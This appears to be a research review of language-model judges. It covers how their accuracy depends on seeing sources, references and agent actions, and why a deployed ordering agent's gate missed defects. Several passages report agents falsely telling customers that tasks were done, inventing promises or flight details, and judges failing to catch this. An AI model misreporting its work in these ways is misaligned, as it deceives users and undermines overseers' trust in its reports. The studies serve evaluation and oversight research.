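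Two judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, checked each response. The OpenAI judge drifted from looking for the banned words to looking for their meanings. It sometimes quoted a banned word that the response did not contain, and more often flagged a word that was in the response but not banned. A human auditor reviewed 18 cases in which the judges disagreed and found one of these faults in 16 of the OpenAI judge's verdicts. Because the audit covered only disagreements, this is not the judge's overall error rate. Its verdict matched the auditor's in 6 of the 18 cases, so in at least four it reached the right verdict for a faulty reason.

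Zhang attributes the drift to the long list of banned words and to the subject, because almost anything written about a fading world is close in meaning to "damping". The fault was rare in two other invented worlds, which had 8 and 11 banned words.

In one of those worlds, which followed Aristotle's physics, "density" was on the list of forbidden words. One model wrote "heavier per equal volume", which means the same thing. That phrase passes a literal word check, but the human audit counted it as a failure because the model had brought in the forbidden idea. A rubric that needs to catch both forbidden words and forbidden ideas could leave the words to a text search and ask the judge a separate question about the ideas.

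## Experiments that change what the judge is shown

A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that it could not determine the cost from them. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge this answer on its own, the judge found nothing wrong in any of three runs. The answer is fluent and declines to guess, as an assistant should when information is missing. When the researchers added the passages to the prompt, the same judge flagged the answer, because the first passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, potentially rising to $400 or $500.

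This judge easily recognized the problem once it had the passages, unlike the judges in CompliBench, which missed violations even when they had all the evidence.

Kumar and colleagues made the same comparison on seven public datasets. Their "blind" judge saw the output and, on some datasets, the question. An informed judge also saw the material the output had to respect, such as a source document or an instruction. Within each comparison, the model, the rest of the prompt and the scoring stayed the same.

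### With and without the source

The cleanest test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people have labeled whether a document supports each claim. Kumar and colleagues scored three judges by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, so a judge that passes every claim gets 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 when they saw only the claim, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the document. Without the document, their scores were within 0.022 of each other, even though the most capable judge, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

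The data-processing argument implies that a stronger model can't recover information missing from its input. In the experiment, knowledge from training made up for very little of the loss, at least for these claims and these three judges.

A low balanced accuracy can come from missed failures or from false alarms. The table shows the two separately for Gemini 2.5 Flash on three datasets. The recall figures for LLM-AggreFact are calculated from the reported balanced accuracy and false-alarm rates. The last column gives Youden's *J*, which is recall plus specificity minus 1.

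| Dataset | Judge saw the source | Recall | Specificity | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact (claims) | No | 58% | 57% | 0.15 |
| | Yes | 74% | 85% | 0.59 |
| FRANK (news summaries) | No | 93% | 20% | 0.13 |
| | Yes | 84% | 69% | 0.54 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | No | 83% | 46% | 0.29 |
| | Yes | 85% | 85% | 0.70 |

Showing the judge the source improved *J* greatly on all three datasets, but it clearly reduced missed failures only on LLM-AggreFact. On the news summaries, the blind judge flagged almost everything and so caught nearly all the faulty sentences. It missed slightly more of them once it had the article. The judge's prompt listed the kinds of error to look for, and on this dataset a complaint in any of three runs counted as a flag. Both choices encourage flagging. With a more lenient prompt, a blind judge might instead pass most of the faulty sentences.

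The rate of missed failures dropped much more on IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A judge that saw the response and a list of possible requirement types caught 38% of the broken requirements. It caught 78% when it was shown the actual instruction, so it still missed about a fifth even with the evidence in its prompt.

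On RAGTruth, the collection that contains the second-floor answer, Opus without the source had an F1 score of 0.217, while Gemini with the source scored 0.336. F1 combines the share of the marked errors that a judge finds with the share of its flagged text that is wrong. The judges without the source flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that had no errors, so much of the gap comes from false alarms.

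Showing Gemini the source raised its recall on RAGTruth by one method of counting but not by the other. When a small language model checked whether each complaint described a marked error, Gemini found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. When any quotation that sufficiently overlapped a marked error counted, it found 95% without the source and 92% with it. The first method is probably more accurate, because the second credits a judge for quoting a faulty sentence even if its complaint is about something else in that sentence. No person checked the individual matches, though a second model mostly gave the same results.

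On HaluEval's conversations, showing the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639, which is within the margin of error. Both judges saw the conversation history, and the blind one lacked only the background knowledge behind the reply. None of the experiments removed an earlier turn, so they don't measure how often a judge would pass the Harbour Grill reply if it couldn't see the turn with the landing time.

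Results are also mixed for judges of harmful content. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compares judges given only a user's request with judges also given information explaining it. The added information consistently helped on one set of prompts and had no significant effect on another.

### Which part of the source the judge needed

A judge may not need the whole source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues picked out the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the text. A judge that saw only these sentences had a recall of 0.908, compared with 0.927 when it saw the full source.

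A judge that saw only the *other* 89% of the source still had a recall of 0.870, which makes that figure less impressive. The relevant sentences mattered more for false alarms, which nearly tripled without them. With only the relevant sentences, the judge raised 3.73 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 3.36 with the full source, so this test missed the researchers' target.

An irrelevant document had a similar effect. When the judge received the source of a different answer, its recall rose from 0.607 to 0.761, but its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. It was flagging more text, and some of the extra flags marked real errors by chance. With the right source, recall was 0.923 and false alarms fell to 7.5. Mixing the right source with ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only about 5 points.

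On HaluEval, the blind judge flagged more correct answers when it saw the user's question (54%) than when it saw the answer alone (20%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and then mark down answers that differed. This explanation is tentative because the two prompts also differed in wording, but it fits the finding in *No Free Labels* that a judge's own wrong answers distort its verdicts.

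Two changes to the format had clearer effects. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, but also lowered recall by half a point. Asking the judge to restate the source before giving its verdict made it slightly worse on long documents, even though most of the restatements were accurate.

### Why a correct reference can mislead

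Each news article in FRANK comes with a reference summary written by a person. Showing Gemini this reference along with the article lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. With the reference alone, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than with neither text.

The judge did worse because it raised more false alarms. With the reference beside the article, it flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%, while its recall rose from 84% to 93%. A reference summary contains what one person selected from the article. If the summary under review correctly mentions a resignation that the reference leaves out, a judge that relies on the reference will treat the resignation as unsupported. Kumar and colleagues suspect that judges rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article, but they did not test this.

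Questions with a single right answer gave the opposite result. On HaluEval, a judge given the reference answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.852 for a judge given the source material and 0.645 for one given neither. Part of the advantage is almost automatic, because a correct answer tends to repeat the reference. But the judge with the reference also caught slightly more of the wrong answers, 88% against 85%.

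Most dialogue replies are closer to the summaries, so a reference reply could do similar damage. It would be safer to give the judge the facts that every good reply must be consistent with, such as the landing time and the opening hours.

### Feedback from a judge that has not seen the task

Developers also use a judge's complaints to revise responses automatically. Kumar and colleagues tested this by giving the judge's report to the model that wrote the response and asking it to revise. They then scored the revision with a program or an answer key. On HaluEval, when simple text matching failed, they used an entailment model, which checks whether one text follows from another. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct after one round of revision, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

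| What the model received | IFEval (requirements) | HaluEval (questions) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (original responses) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from a blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Result of the automatic check | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the models did worse with the blind judge's feedback than with no feedback. When told only to revise, they could reread the original instruction and correct themselves, and they fixed 98 of the 1,664 requirements and broke 56. With the blind judge's feedback, they fixed 90 but broke 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331. The models broke the other 146, which the judge had not mentioned, while editing something else. In a separate run with three rounds of feedback on 300 responses, the share of requirements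 met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

The blind judge saw neither the user's request nor the requirements, which made its task unusually hard. Many deployed judges see the request but not the developer's separate instructions. To imitate that, Kumar and colleagues removed the checkable requirements from each request and showed the judge the rest. Its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points, while an instruction to revise raised it by about 6. This result is a more realistic warning for developers whose judges don't see the full system prompt, but it comes from an extra run on one dataset.

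The other two datasets don't show that blind feedback is worse than none. On HaluEval, the blind judge's report and the bare instruction to revise did about equal harm. On arithmetic, the bare instruction did by far the most harm, probably because a model told to revise a finished solution tends to change it even when it was already right.

The effect of informed feedback depended on which model was the judge. Even when Gemini was shown the arithmetic problems, its feedback broke more solutions than it fixed. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, informed feedback improved the results on all three datasets, while blind feedback lowered them on all three.

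Most of this harm comes from false alarms, because a missed failure only leaves the existing defect in place. For example, a judge that overlooked the closing time would leave the Harbour Grill reply unchanged.

### How far to trust these results

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak work at a company called Hosho, and they ran and scored the experiments themselves. They wrote down their predictions before the runs, but in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm the dates. They had seen some of the results before they wrote the first prediction, and they say which ones.

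They tested 81 parts of their predictions, of which 32 met the numerical target and 50 went in the predicted direction. Some of the misses were narrow. For example, they predicted that a judge would catch at most 35% of the broken IFEval requirements without the instruction and at least 85% with it. The actual figures were 38% and 78%, which counts as a miss despite the large effect. Others were real failures, including nearly all the attempts to use information theory to predict results for individual items.

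The large difference between blind and informed judges is better supported than the finer results. It appeared with three judges in all 11 parts of LLM-AggreFact, and the labels came from people with no stake in the study. The results on the relevant 11% of the source and on repeated rounds of feedback each come from a single run with one judge model. Seeing the source can also make a judge less accurate. In translation from English into German and Russian, the judge found 7 to 11 percentage points fewer errors after seeing the original sentence.

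### Judges that had the context and still chose badly

ContextualJudgeBench tests what remains difficult after a judge has the source. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, assembled 2,000 pairs of responses, each with the passages or document that the responses should rely on. They told judges to apply four criteria in order:

1. A response should refuse to answer only if the context lacks the information.
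2. If both responses attempt an answer, the one that stays faithful to the context wins.
3. If both are faithful, the more complete one wins.
4. If both are equally complete, the more concise one wins.

Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to choose correctly both times, so guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's o1 came first among 20 models with 55.3%, followed by o3-mini with 52.6%.

o1 handled errors like the second-floor answer best. When the context contained the answer and one response refused to answer, o1 chose correctly 96% of the time. When the context lacked the answer and one response made one up while the other refused, o1 consistently chose the refusal only 48% of the time. So a judge with the source may easily catch an assistant that is too cautious but still miss one that invents an answer. The judges also did badly on conciseness. In question answering, o1 picked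 the more concise response in only 15% of pairs, well below chance, apparently because it preferred longer responses.

Telling the judges which of the four criteria decided each pair helped only a little. Judges also often made the correct choice for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o check the explanations of six judges, and when a choice counted only if its explanation used the right criterion, the judges' scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4o may have misread some explanations, but a drop that large suggests that a correct choice is weak evidence that a judge noticed the defect.

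These results don't contradict the benefit Kumar and colleagues found, because Xu and colleagues always supplied the context and so did not measure what it adds. Their pairs are also deliberately difficult, and a score that requires two correct choices isn't comparable with balanced accuracy.

Newer scores on the benchmark come mostly from reward models. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) trained one with 24 billion parameters on 4,000 pairs of answers based on retrieved documents, and it scored 75.2%. A reward model rates each response separately, so order can't affect it, and guessing would score 50% instead of 25%. If each judge could reliably pick the right response for some pairs and guessed on the rest, those pairs would make up about 40% of the total for o1 and about 50% for the trained model. The improvement over o1 is therefore smaller than the raw scores suggest.

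The trained model chose correctly in 82% of the pairs where a refusal was right, compared with 23% for the best earlier reward model. When Coman and colleagues left the retrieved documents out of the training examples, its overall score fell to 56.9%, so it needed training in how to use a source as well as access to one.

Smaller models without such training are still weak. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested 14 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters on part of the benchmark and found most of them barely better than guessing. These models tended to favor shorter responses, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues saw, probably because the scoring method added up the log-probability of every word, which penalizes length. Neither of the newer studies tested a leading model from 2026, so o1's 55% is a poor guide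 to how the best current judges would score.

### Questions written for a single conversation

Another way to change a judge's input is to tell it what to check in each conversation. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) did this for 273 conversations of up to ten turns. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has nut allergies. He later asks for dessert recipes to make for her, without repeating the allergy. A recipe with almonds would answer the request as worded but still be a pragmatic failure.

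The researchers first gave judges based on GPT-4o and Claude the whole conversation and general criteria for passing and failing. The judges agreed with human raters only about 37% of the time. The raters had passed roughly 23% of the responses, so a judge that failed every response would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. The judges must therefore have passed most of the bad responses. Their recall of bad responses must have been between 18%, if they passed every good response, and 49%, if they passed none of the good ones.

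Then a person wrote one yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts. Agreement rose sharply to 94%, even though the judges read much less text. They needed only the final response because the question's writer had already connected the allergy to the recipes, so the judges only had to look for nuts.

Each question, like an extra line in a rubric, covers only a failure that somebody has foreseen. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a later test with spoken conversations, contributors talk to a model until it fails and then write criteria for the turn where it failed. This works well for checking whether other models make the same mistake, but it can't reveal a new kind of mistake in live traffic.

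The 94% may also be too favorable because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations whose questions the judges of the time could answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* also says in a note that MultiChallenge's default judge, GPT-4o, "frequently mis-scores" responses. When OpenAI switched to o3-mini, which it found more accurate on the samples it inspected, all eight models' scores rose. GPT-4.1 went from 38% to 46% and GPT-4o from 28% to 40%. If o3-mini was right in most of these cases, GPT-4o had been marking many acceptable responses as failures.

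More recent judges also disagree when they apply the same rubric. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of long instructions over several turns, has three judges score the same responses from 14 models. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The gap of about 7 points is larger than the difference between some successive models, though it doesn't show which judge was right.

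Writing the questions takes a lot of work. A trained person took an average of 74 minutes to produce each MultiChallenge example when models had drafted the conversation, including time spent editing the draft, and 154 minutes when starting from nothing.

For live traffic, a model would have to write the rubrics, as a copy of GPT-5.4 did for ProactBench. For the airport conversation, a good question would be whether someone who lands at 11 pm could still eat at the restaurant. But in ProactBench the model wrote each rubric for a need planted in the dialogue, whereas in live traffic it would first have to notice that the landing time matters, which the judge tends to miss.

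## What a deployed ordering agent's judge missed

A judge in a commercial product usually has only a general rubric, unlike the judges in MultiChallenge and ProactBench. *Catching One in Five*, by Sawyer Zhang, Alexander Wang and Sophie Lei of Lumivate, compares one such judge's output with human reviews of the same conversations.

The judge grades an agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in Southeast Asia. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart, answers questions about products and applies dietary restrictions. It should place an order only after the customer confirms it. The study used the version for a coffee brand in Singapore, whose customers write in English, Mandarin or a mix of the two.

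### How the tests, the judge and the gate worked

A program generated conversations between the real agent and simulated customers by picking at random from 34 types of scenario, such as repeating a usual order, ordering for a large group or cancelling. It also varied the language, the number of customer turns (mostly five to nine), and whether the customer was anonymous or had saved favorites.

A language-model judge then graded each conversation pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization. It gave a reason for each score and could note a suspected bug. The system logged every failing score and turned recurring problems into permanent tests.

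The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule for a particular turn. It didn't use the judge's scores or notes, so a conversation could fail in all three categories and still pass the gate.

To find what the automated judge missed, reviewers read the full transcripts and the record of the software tools the agent used. They counted a problem as recurring only if it appeared in several conversations, scenario types or languages.

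### What the reviewers found

In conversations 166 to 196, reviewers found nine recurring problems. The automated system had caught two of them (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In conversations 166 to 265, reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. The gate had passed all 100 of those conversations, so it caught none of the defects (95% confidence interval 0% to 14%).

The two results overlap because both batches include the first 31 conversations. This overlap makes the 22% puzzling, since the researchers credit the gate with the two catches, yet the gate failed none of those conversations. The catches probably came from the log of low scores. If so, 22% is the log's catch rate, and the gate's is 0%.

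The researchers also say the 23 defects were "in the ledger", their name for that log. If the judge's own low scores put them there, the 0% shows only that the gate did not act on those scores.

The interval around the 0% recall adds little because the gate could not act on a low quality score. Even over 10,000 conversations, it would have caught such defects only when they also broke a fixed rule.

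A later review covered 160 new conversations, which the program generated after developers had fixed some of the earlier problems. Reviewers raised 147 suspected issues. A second stage of review, meant to refute each one, confirmed 85. Some were recurring problems that the gate had again let through.

These findings all come from one agent serving one brand. The researchers acknowledge that their program generated unusually many scenarios where the agent must track earlier turns, such as complicated dietary requests and cancellations. Real customers would probably cause a larger share of simpler failures. The 23 defects also rest on a single analyst's review.

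### Two orders that can look fine at the end

In one test, the customer asks what is in the cart, then says they have just realized they are allergic to dairy and tells the agent to "go ahead and confirm anyway". The researchers quote only the customer, so suppose the cart contains a flat white and the agent replies, "Done! Your order is confirmed. Enjoy your coffee!"

That reply does what the customer's last message asks, in a friendly tone. To catch the error, a judge has to compare the allergy in that message with the cart contents in the agent's previous reply, and use the fact that a flat white contains milk. A judge given only the last exchange can't make this comparison because the flat white isn't in its input.

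The word "anyway" makes the case less clear-cut, because the customer may be buying the coffee for a friend or may not have thought about the milk. The researchers think the agent should check the cart against the allergy before placing the order. Asking whether to switch to oat milk would take one more turn and work in either case.

In another test, the customer asks for the total for "my flat white", then how much caffeine a flat white has, then whether it is stronger than a latte. The last message, "ok cool, just confirm my order," refers to the flat white from three turns earlier. The agent could order a latte, because that was the last drink mentioned, and send the same cheerful confirmation.

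The confirmation doesn't name the drink, so nothing in its wording is false. A judge has to work out that "my order" means the flat white from the first exchange and then compare that with the order the agent sent. This requires the record of the agent's actions as well as the complete conversation. The researchers mention similar failures for this case, in which the agent loses the order or changes its price without telling the customer. To catch a changed price, the judge would have to compare the first total with the amount charged.

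Both are cross-turn failures. A single-turn failure is visible in one reply, such as when the agent made up a statistic about 17% of orders or answered in Vietnamese during an English conversation. A wrong price falls in between, because it appears in one reply but the judge needs the cart to check it. The researchers rate the judge as moderately good at catching the made-up statistic and the wrong language, and as poor or almost useless on cross-turn failures. They give no counts for these ratings, so the pattern is plausible but not measured.

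A confident last message may also mislead a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer-service runs. In 45% of the failed runs for an airline and 47% for a retailer, the agent told the customer it had done something that the database didn't show.

Five judge models read complete transcripts of such runs, mixed with successful ones. Advani measured the probability that a judge rated a random false claim of success as more suspicious than a random real success. Guessing would score 0.5. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message, and 0.63 when Advani gave it the full task specification.

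Advani concludes that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of success. That is probably part of the explanation, but hiding the closing message helped only slightly and made one of the five judges a little worse. So the judges must also have had trouble telling from the rest of the transcript whether the agent had done the job.

### Noticing, recording and acting

The ordering agent's judge could add notes to its verdicts. In 125 of 220 conversations (57%), it wrote a note about a suspected bug. The researchers sorted these notes by keyword.

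| Subject of the note | Notes | Filed under brand voice | Conversations the gate failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Cart contents | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product knowledge or tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 125 | 121 | 0 |

The evidence that the gate fails to act on the judge's assessments is conclusive, whether or not the judge's notes were correct. The researchers confirmed in the code that the gate ignores the judge's scores, and it passed all 220 conversations. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent responded and the judge wrote a note. Because the gate ignores the scores, no statistical correction can recover the true failure rate from its output.

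There is also good evidence that the judge miscategorized problems. It filed 113 of its 114 notes on order confirmation or cart contents under brand voice, where a problem such as a missing drink clearly doesn't belong. The rubric has no category for 15 of the 30 recurring problems found across all the reviews, which concerned tracking the order, enforcing rules such as confirmation, recovering from a misunderstanding, or safety.

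Missing categories may not be the whole explanation, though. The judge also filed both notes on product knowledge under brand voice, although the researchers consider intent a partial fit for such problems. An agent that ignores an explicit "confirm" has arguably also misunderstood the customer's intent. The judge seems to have used brand voice for almost any complaint. As long as the gate did not use the scores, even a perfect rubric would not have changed what it passed.

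Whether the judge failed to detect defects is much less certain. The researchers conclude that it often detected them, but they did not compare its notes with the reviewers' findings. They had two people label 80 sampled conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so at least one of them found a defect in 16 (20%).

The judge wrote notes on 125 of the 220 conversations (57%). If the sample is typical, about two-thirds of those notes were on conversations in which neither person found anything wrong. Some of these notes may describe real defects that both people missed, but a judge that flags order confirmation in nearly half of all conversations will sometimes be right by chance. If the gate had failed every conversation with a note, many of the 125 failures could have been false alarms.

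It is also unclear whether the judge was given the transcript or only the last turn, because the researchers describe it both ways. If it was given only the last turn, it missed some defects because the evidence wasn't in its input. So zero gate recall can't be taken as a measure of the model's ability to recognize these failures.

The researchers propose two fixes but have tested neither. One is to show the judge how the cart, the proposed order and any declared allergies changed between turns, or to let it call the tool the agent uses to view the cart. The other is to add the missing categories and fail conversations at the gate for problems in those categories. They expect the new categories to improve the labels but to uncover few additional cross-turn failures, because a judge needs the earlier turns to find those.

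### Showing the judge what the agent did

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a test close to the first proposal, using a simulated support desk for refunds. A scripted agent handled each request correctly, and a program then introduced a single fault into a copy of the run. Comparing a judge's verdicts on the two versions shows whether it detects the fault or tends to flag runs regardless.

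The table shows the share of runs flagged by a set of fixed rules and by two versions of a judge based on Qwen 2.5 14B, a small model from 2024.

| Type of run | Number | Fixed rules | Judge that sees only the request and the reply | Judge that checks every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault that leaves the reply unchanged | 200 | 75% | 55% | 100% |
| Agent stops too early | 50 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
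| Reply contains an invented promise | 50 | 0% | 50% | 18% |
| No fault | 100 | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The judge flagged 55% of the failures that left the agent's text unchanged, such as refunding the wrong amount while stating the right one. It flagged the correct twins, which had the same text, just as often, so none of the 55% was detection. It flagged 50% of the invented promises, only 16 percentage points above its rate on their twins.

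The judge's instructions mattered as well as the evidence. Mohammadi also showed the judge every step but asked it only whether the reply was good. The judge still caught every refund with the wrong amount or without an eligibility check, but it caught only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. This gives some support to both proposals for the ordering agent, whose judge needed the record of events and an instruction to look for procedural errors.

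The judge that checked every step caught the invented promises in only 9 of 50 attempts. Eight of the 9 catches involved one wording, an apology with a voucher, which it caught every time. It caught the other three wordings once in 42 attempts. One reply it missed ended by claiming that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, but the records showed no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, found each one correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

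The step-checking judge also did less well when a model, rather than a script, controlled the agent. Automatic checks found faults in 13 of 60 such runs, and the judge flagged 6 of them. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if it had resolved the problem. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the checks, while the step-checking judge flagged 4 of those. A stronger model might do better on both tests.

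### Letting the judge use tools

A judge can also look for evidence itself. In *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), judges decided whether AI agents had succeeded at web searches, changes to files and databases, and edits to office documents. In one condition, the judge read a record of what the agent had done. In the other, it could also use tools, for example to open the edited document or query the database after the agent had finished.

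Tools raised the average F1 score from 59 to 72 out of 100 for GPT-5 mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5 mini's gain ranged from 2 points on databases to 31 on presentations. More reasoning did not reliably help, as GPT-5 mini with tools scored 72 at its low reasoning setting, 76 at medium and 74 at high.

Only one of the two judges with tools beat the leading judges without them, contrary to what Shi and colleagues write. GPT-5 mini scored 72 with tools, below Gemini 3 Pro's 75 without them. Comparing each model with and without tools gives better evidence and shows a substantial gain. However, none of the tasks was a customer conversation, and F1 doesn't show how much of the gain came from accepting fewer failures.

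Tools are less useful when there is nothing to look up. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that use tools or several cooperating models with ordinary trained judges on three collections of fixed responses, and found no consistent advantage for the more elaborate judges. On JudgeBench, the best of them scored 66.7%, while the best ordinary judge scored 67.7%. This comparison is rough because the judges used different underlying models.

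You et al. also list new ways for such judges to go wrong. They can check the wrong claim, retrieve weak evidence or misread a tool's output, and each extra step adds cost and delay. In the flat white example, a judge that opened the cart would see the latte, but it would still have to infer that "my order" meant something else.

### Checks that need no language model

Ordinary code could catch part of that failure. Before the agent places an order, it could compare the items and total with those in the agent's last proposal and stop the order if they differ. *Catching One in Five* doesn't test this, but experiments in other fields show why a direct check can be better than relying on a judge.

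*Vibe Building* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to design building structures and a simulator to test them. When the researchers replaced the simulator's verdict with that of a model that was given the design but no simulation results, 58% of the designs it accepted were failures. With a stronger model as the judge, the figure was 57%. The simulator-based check made no such errors, but the study's standard for failure also came from the simulator.

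Fixed checks miss any failure that no rule covers. Mohammadi's rules caught none of the invented promises because no rule checked the text of the reply. They also missed the runs in which the agent looked up the order twice. An added rule on the required sequence of steps caught all 50 of those runs, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 model-driven runs that the original checks had passed.

Checking only the final state of a database has a similar weakness. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked at airline and retail conversations from τ-bench, a test that mainly checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. They had GPT-5 review the runs that τ-bench counted as successes, and it found violations in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the agent. Some agents had misstated company policy or made up flight details. When GPT-5 was the agent, it repeatedly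 promised an action after the user confirmed it and then did not carry it out.

Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed about 95% of them. They did not search the unflagged runs the same way, so GPT-5 may have missed other violations. A database check would pass the coffee order if it correctly listed a flat white, even if the agent had told the customer the wrong caffeine content.

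Developers can use both a model judge and checks in code, and decide which can overrule the other. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) combined them in a system that automatically rewrites the prompts of other AI systems, mostly ones that review contracts. A model judge had to approve each change, but code could reject a change the judge had approved, and the system undid any change that lowered the measured pass rate.

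In about 50 rounds, these automatic controls rejected or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of them before tests showed that they made performance worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 89% to 33%. These counts leave out any mistakes the controls missed, and for some tasks another language model helped decide the pass rate.

A gate that does use a judge's scores can also fail, as an early prototype showed. A model had replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, so the judge returned text with no scores. The software filled in 3 out of 5 for every missing score. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scores, so the gate selected the broken prompt as the best. If developers connect the ordering agent's gate to its judge, they will need to treat missing scores as errors.

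Wahi reworded a judge's rubric in four rounds, with changes including stricter definitions and limits on scores for serious faults, but the judge's agreement with the reference ratings of 54 software projects did not improve. Asking the judge for its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement from 43% to 52%, or five more projects. A model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 projects. Wahi also proposes splitting the judge into four roles, with one arguing for the work and another against it, but has not tested that design.

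## Comparisons between judges and human experts

Much professional work can't be checked against a database or a written rule, as a coffee order can. To test language-model judges on that kind of work, researchers have specialists grade the same outputs and look at where their grades differ from the judges'.

### A ruling that misapplied the law

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The exam requires candidates to write a ruling on a set case, and the models had the same time limits as the human candidates. The official committee marked the three rulings out of 100. GPT-4o then marked them using the committee's criteria and the reference answers.

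| Ruling written by | Substance, out of 90 (committee / judge) | Language, out of 10 (committee / judge) | Total (committee / judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 / 80 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 / 82 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 / 77 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

In this case, a public buyer had rejected a company's bid over an incomplete document. According to the reference answers, Article 107(2) of the procurement law required the buyer to ask the company to complete the document before rejecting the bid. Bielik, a Polish language model, relied instead on Article 107(3), which prohibits supplementing documents, and so misidentified the central legal question. The language-model judge detected that Bielik's ruling discussed the wrong paragraph, but labelled this "a minor discrepancy" and gave the ruling 28 of the 30 points for use of the law, while the committee gave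 it none.

The judge had the right answer in its prompt and found the difference, but underestimated its importance. It made a plainer mistake with Claude's ruling, writing that the provisions were "correctly referenced" when the ruling cited articles that don't exist. Its prompt didn't include the statute, so it could only have checked the citations from memory.

The judge's rubric also lacked the exam's rule that a ruling with a fundamental error fails however many points it earns. The committee would have disqualified all three under this rule, but the judge could only deduct points under eight headings. It gave marks of 85 to 90, far above the pass mark of 50, so Karp and colleagues understate the problem when they write that it sometimes rated fatally flawed work as "near-passing".

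Karp and colleagues attribute the judge's high marks to its overvaluing style and length. The evidence on style is fairly good, because the judge's language marks for the two better rulings were close to the committee's while its marks for substance were far too high. The evidence on length is weaker, because the judge gave the longest ruling its highest mark by only two points and criticized all three rulings for long or dense passages. It called Bielik's ruling verbose, whereas the committee found it too brief to understand.

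Three rulings are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, and GPT-4o is an old model. The committee also knew that AI had written the texts, although its members said knowing this made no difference because the rulings were so much worse than the human candidates'. Bias could explain part of the 51-to-77-point gap, but probably not all of it.

### Whether judges are too lenient

A newer judge was also too lenient, though much less so, with an assistant that answers students' questions about postponing exams. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and three people score the assistant's answers to 43 questions. Each answer was given 0, 1 or 2 for correctness and the same for groundedness, meaning whether the policy documents supported it. The paper doesn't describe the three people as experts in university policy.

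The judge's average correctness score was 1.442, and the human raters' was 1.240. Weighted *κ* between the judge and the human raters, which gives partial credit when two scores are one point apart, was 0.144. The judge's correctness score matched the human median on 18 of the 43 answers. The human raters agreed more with one another, with an average weighted *κ* of 0.60 between pairs. On groundedness, the judge's average was close to theirs (1.667 and 1.632), and *κ* was 0.400.

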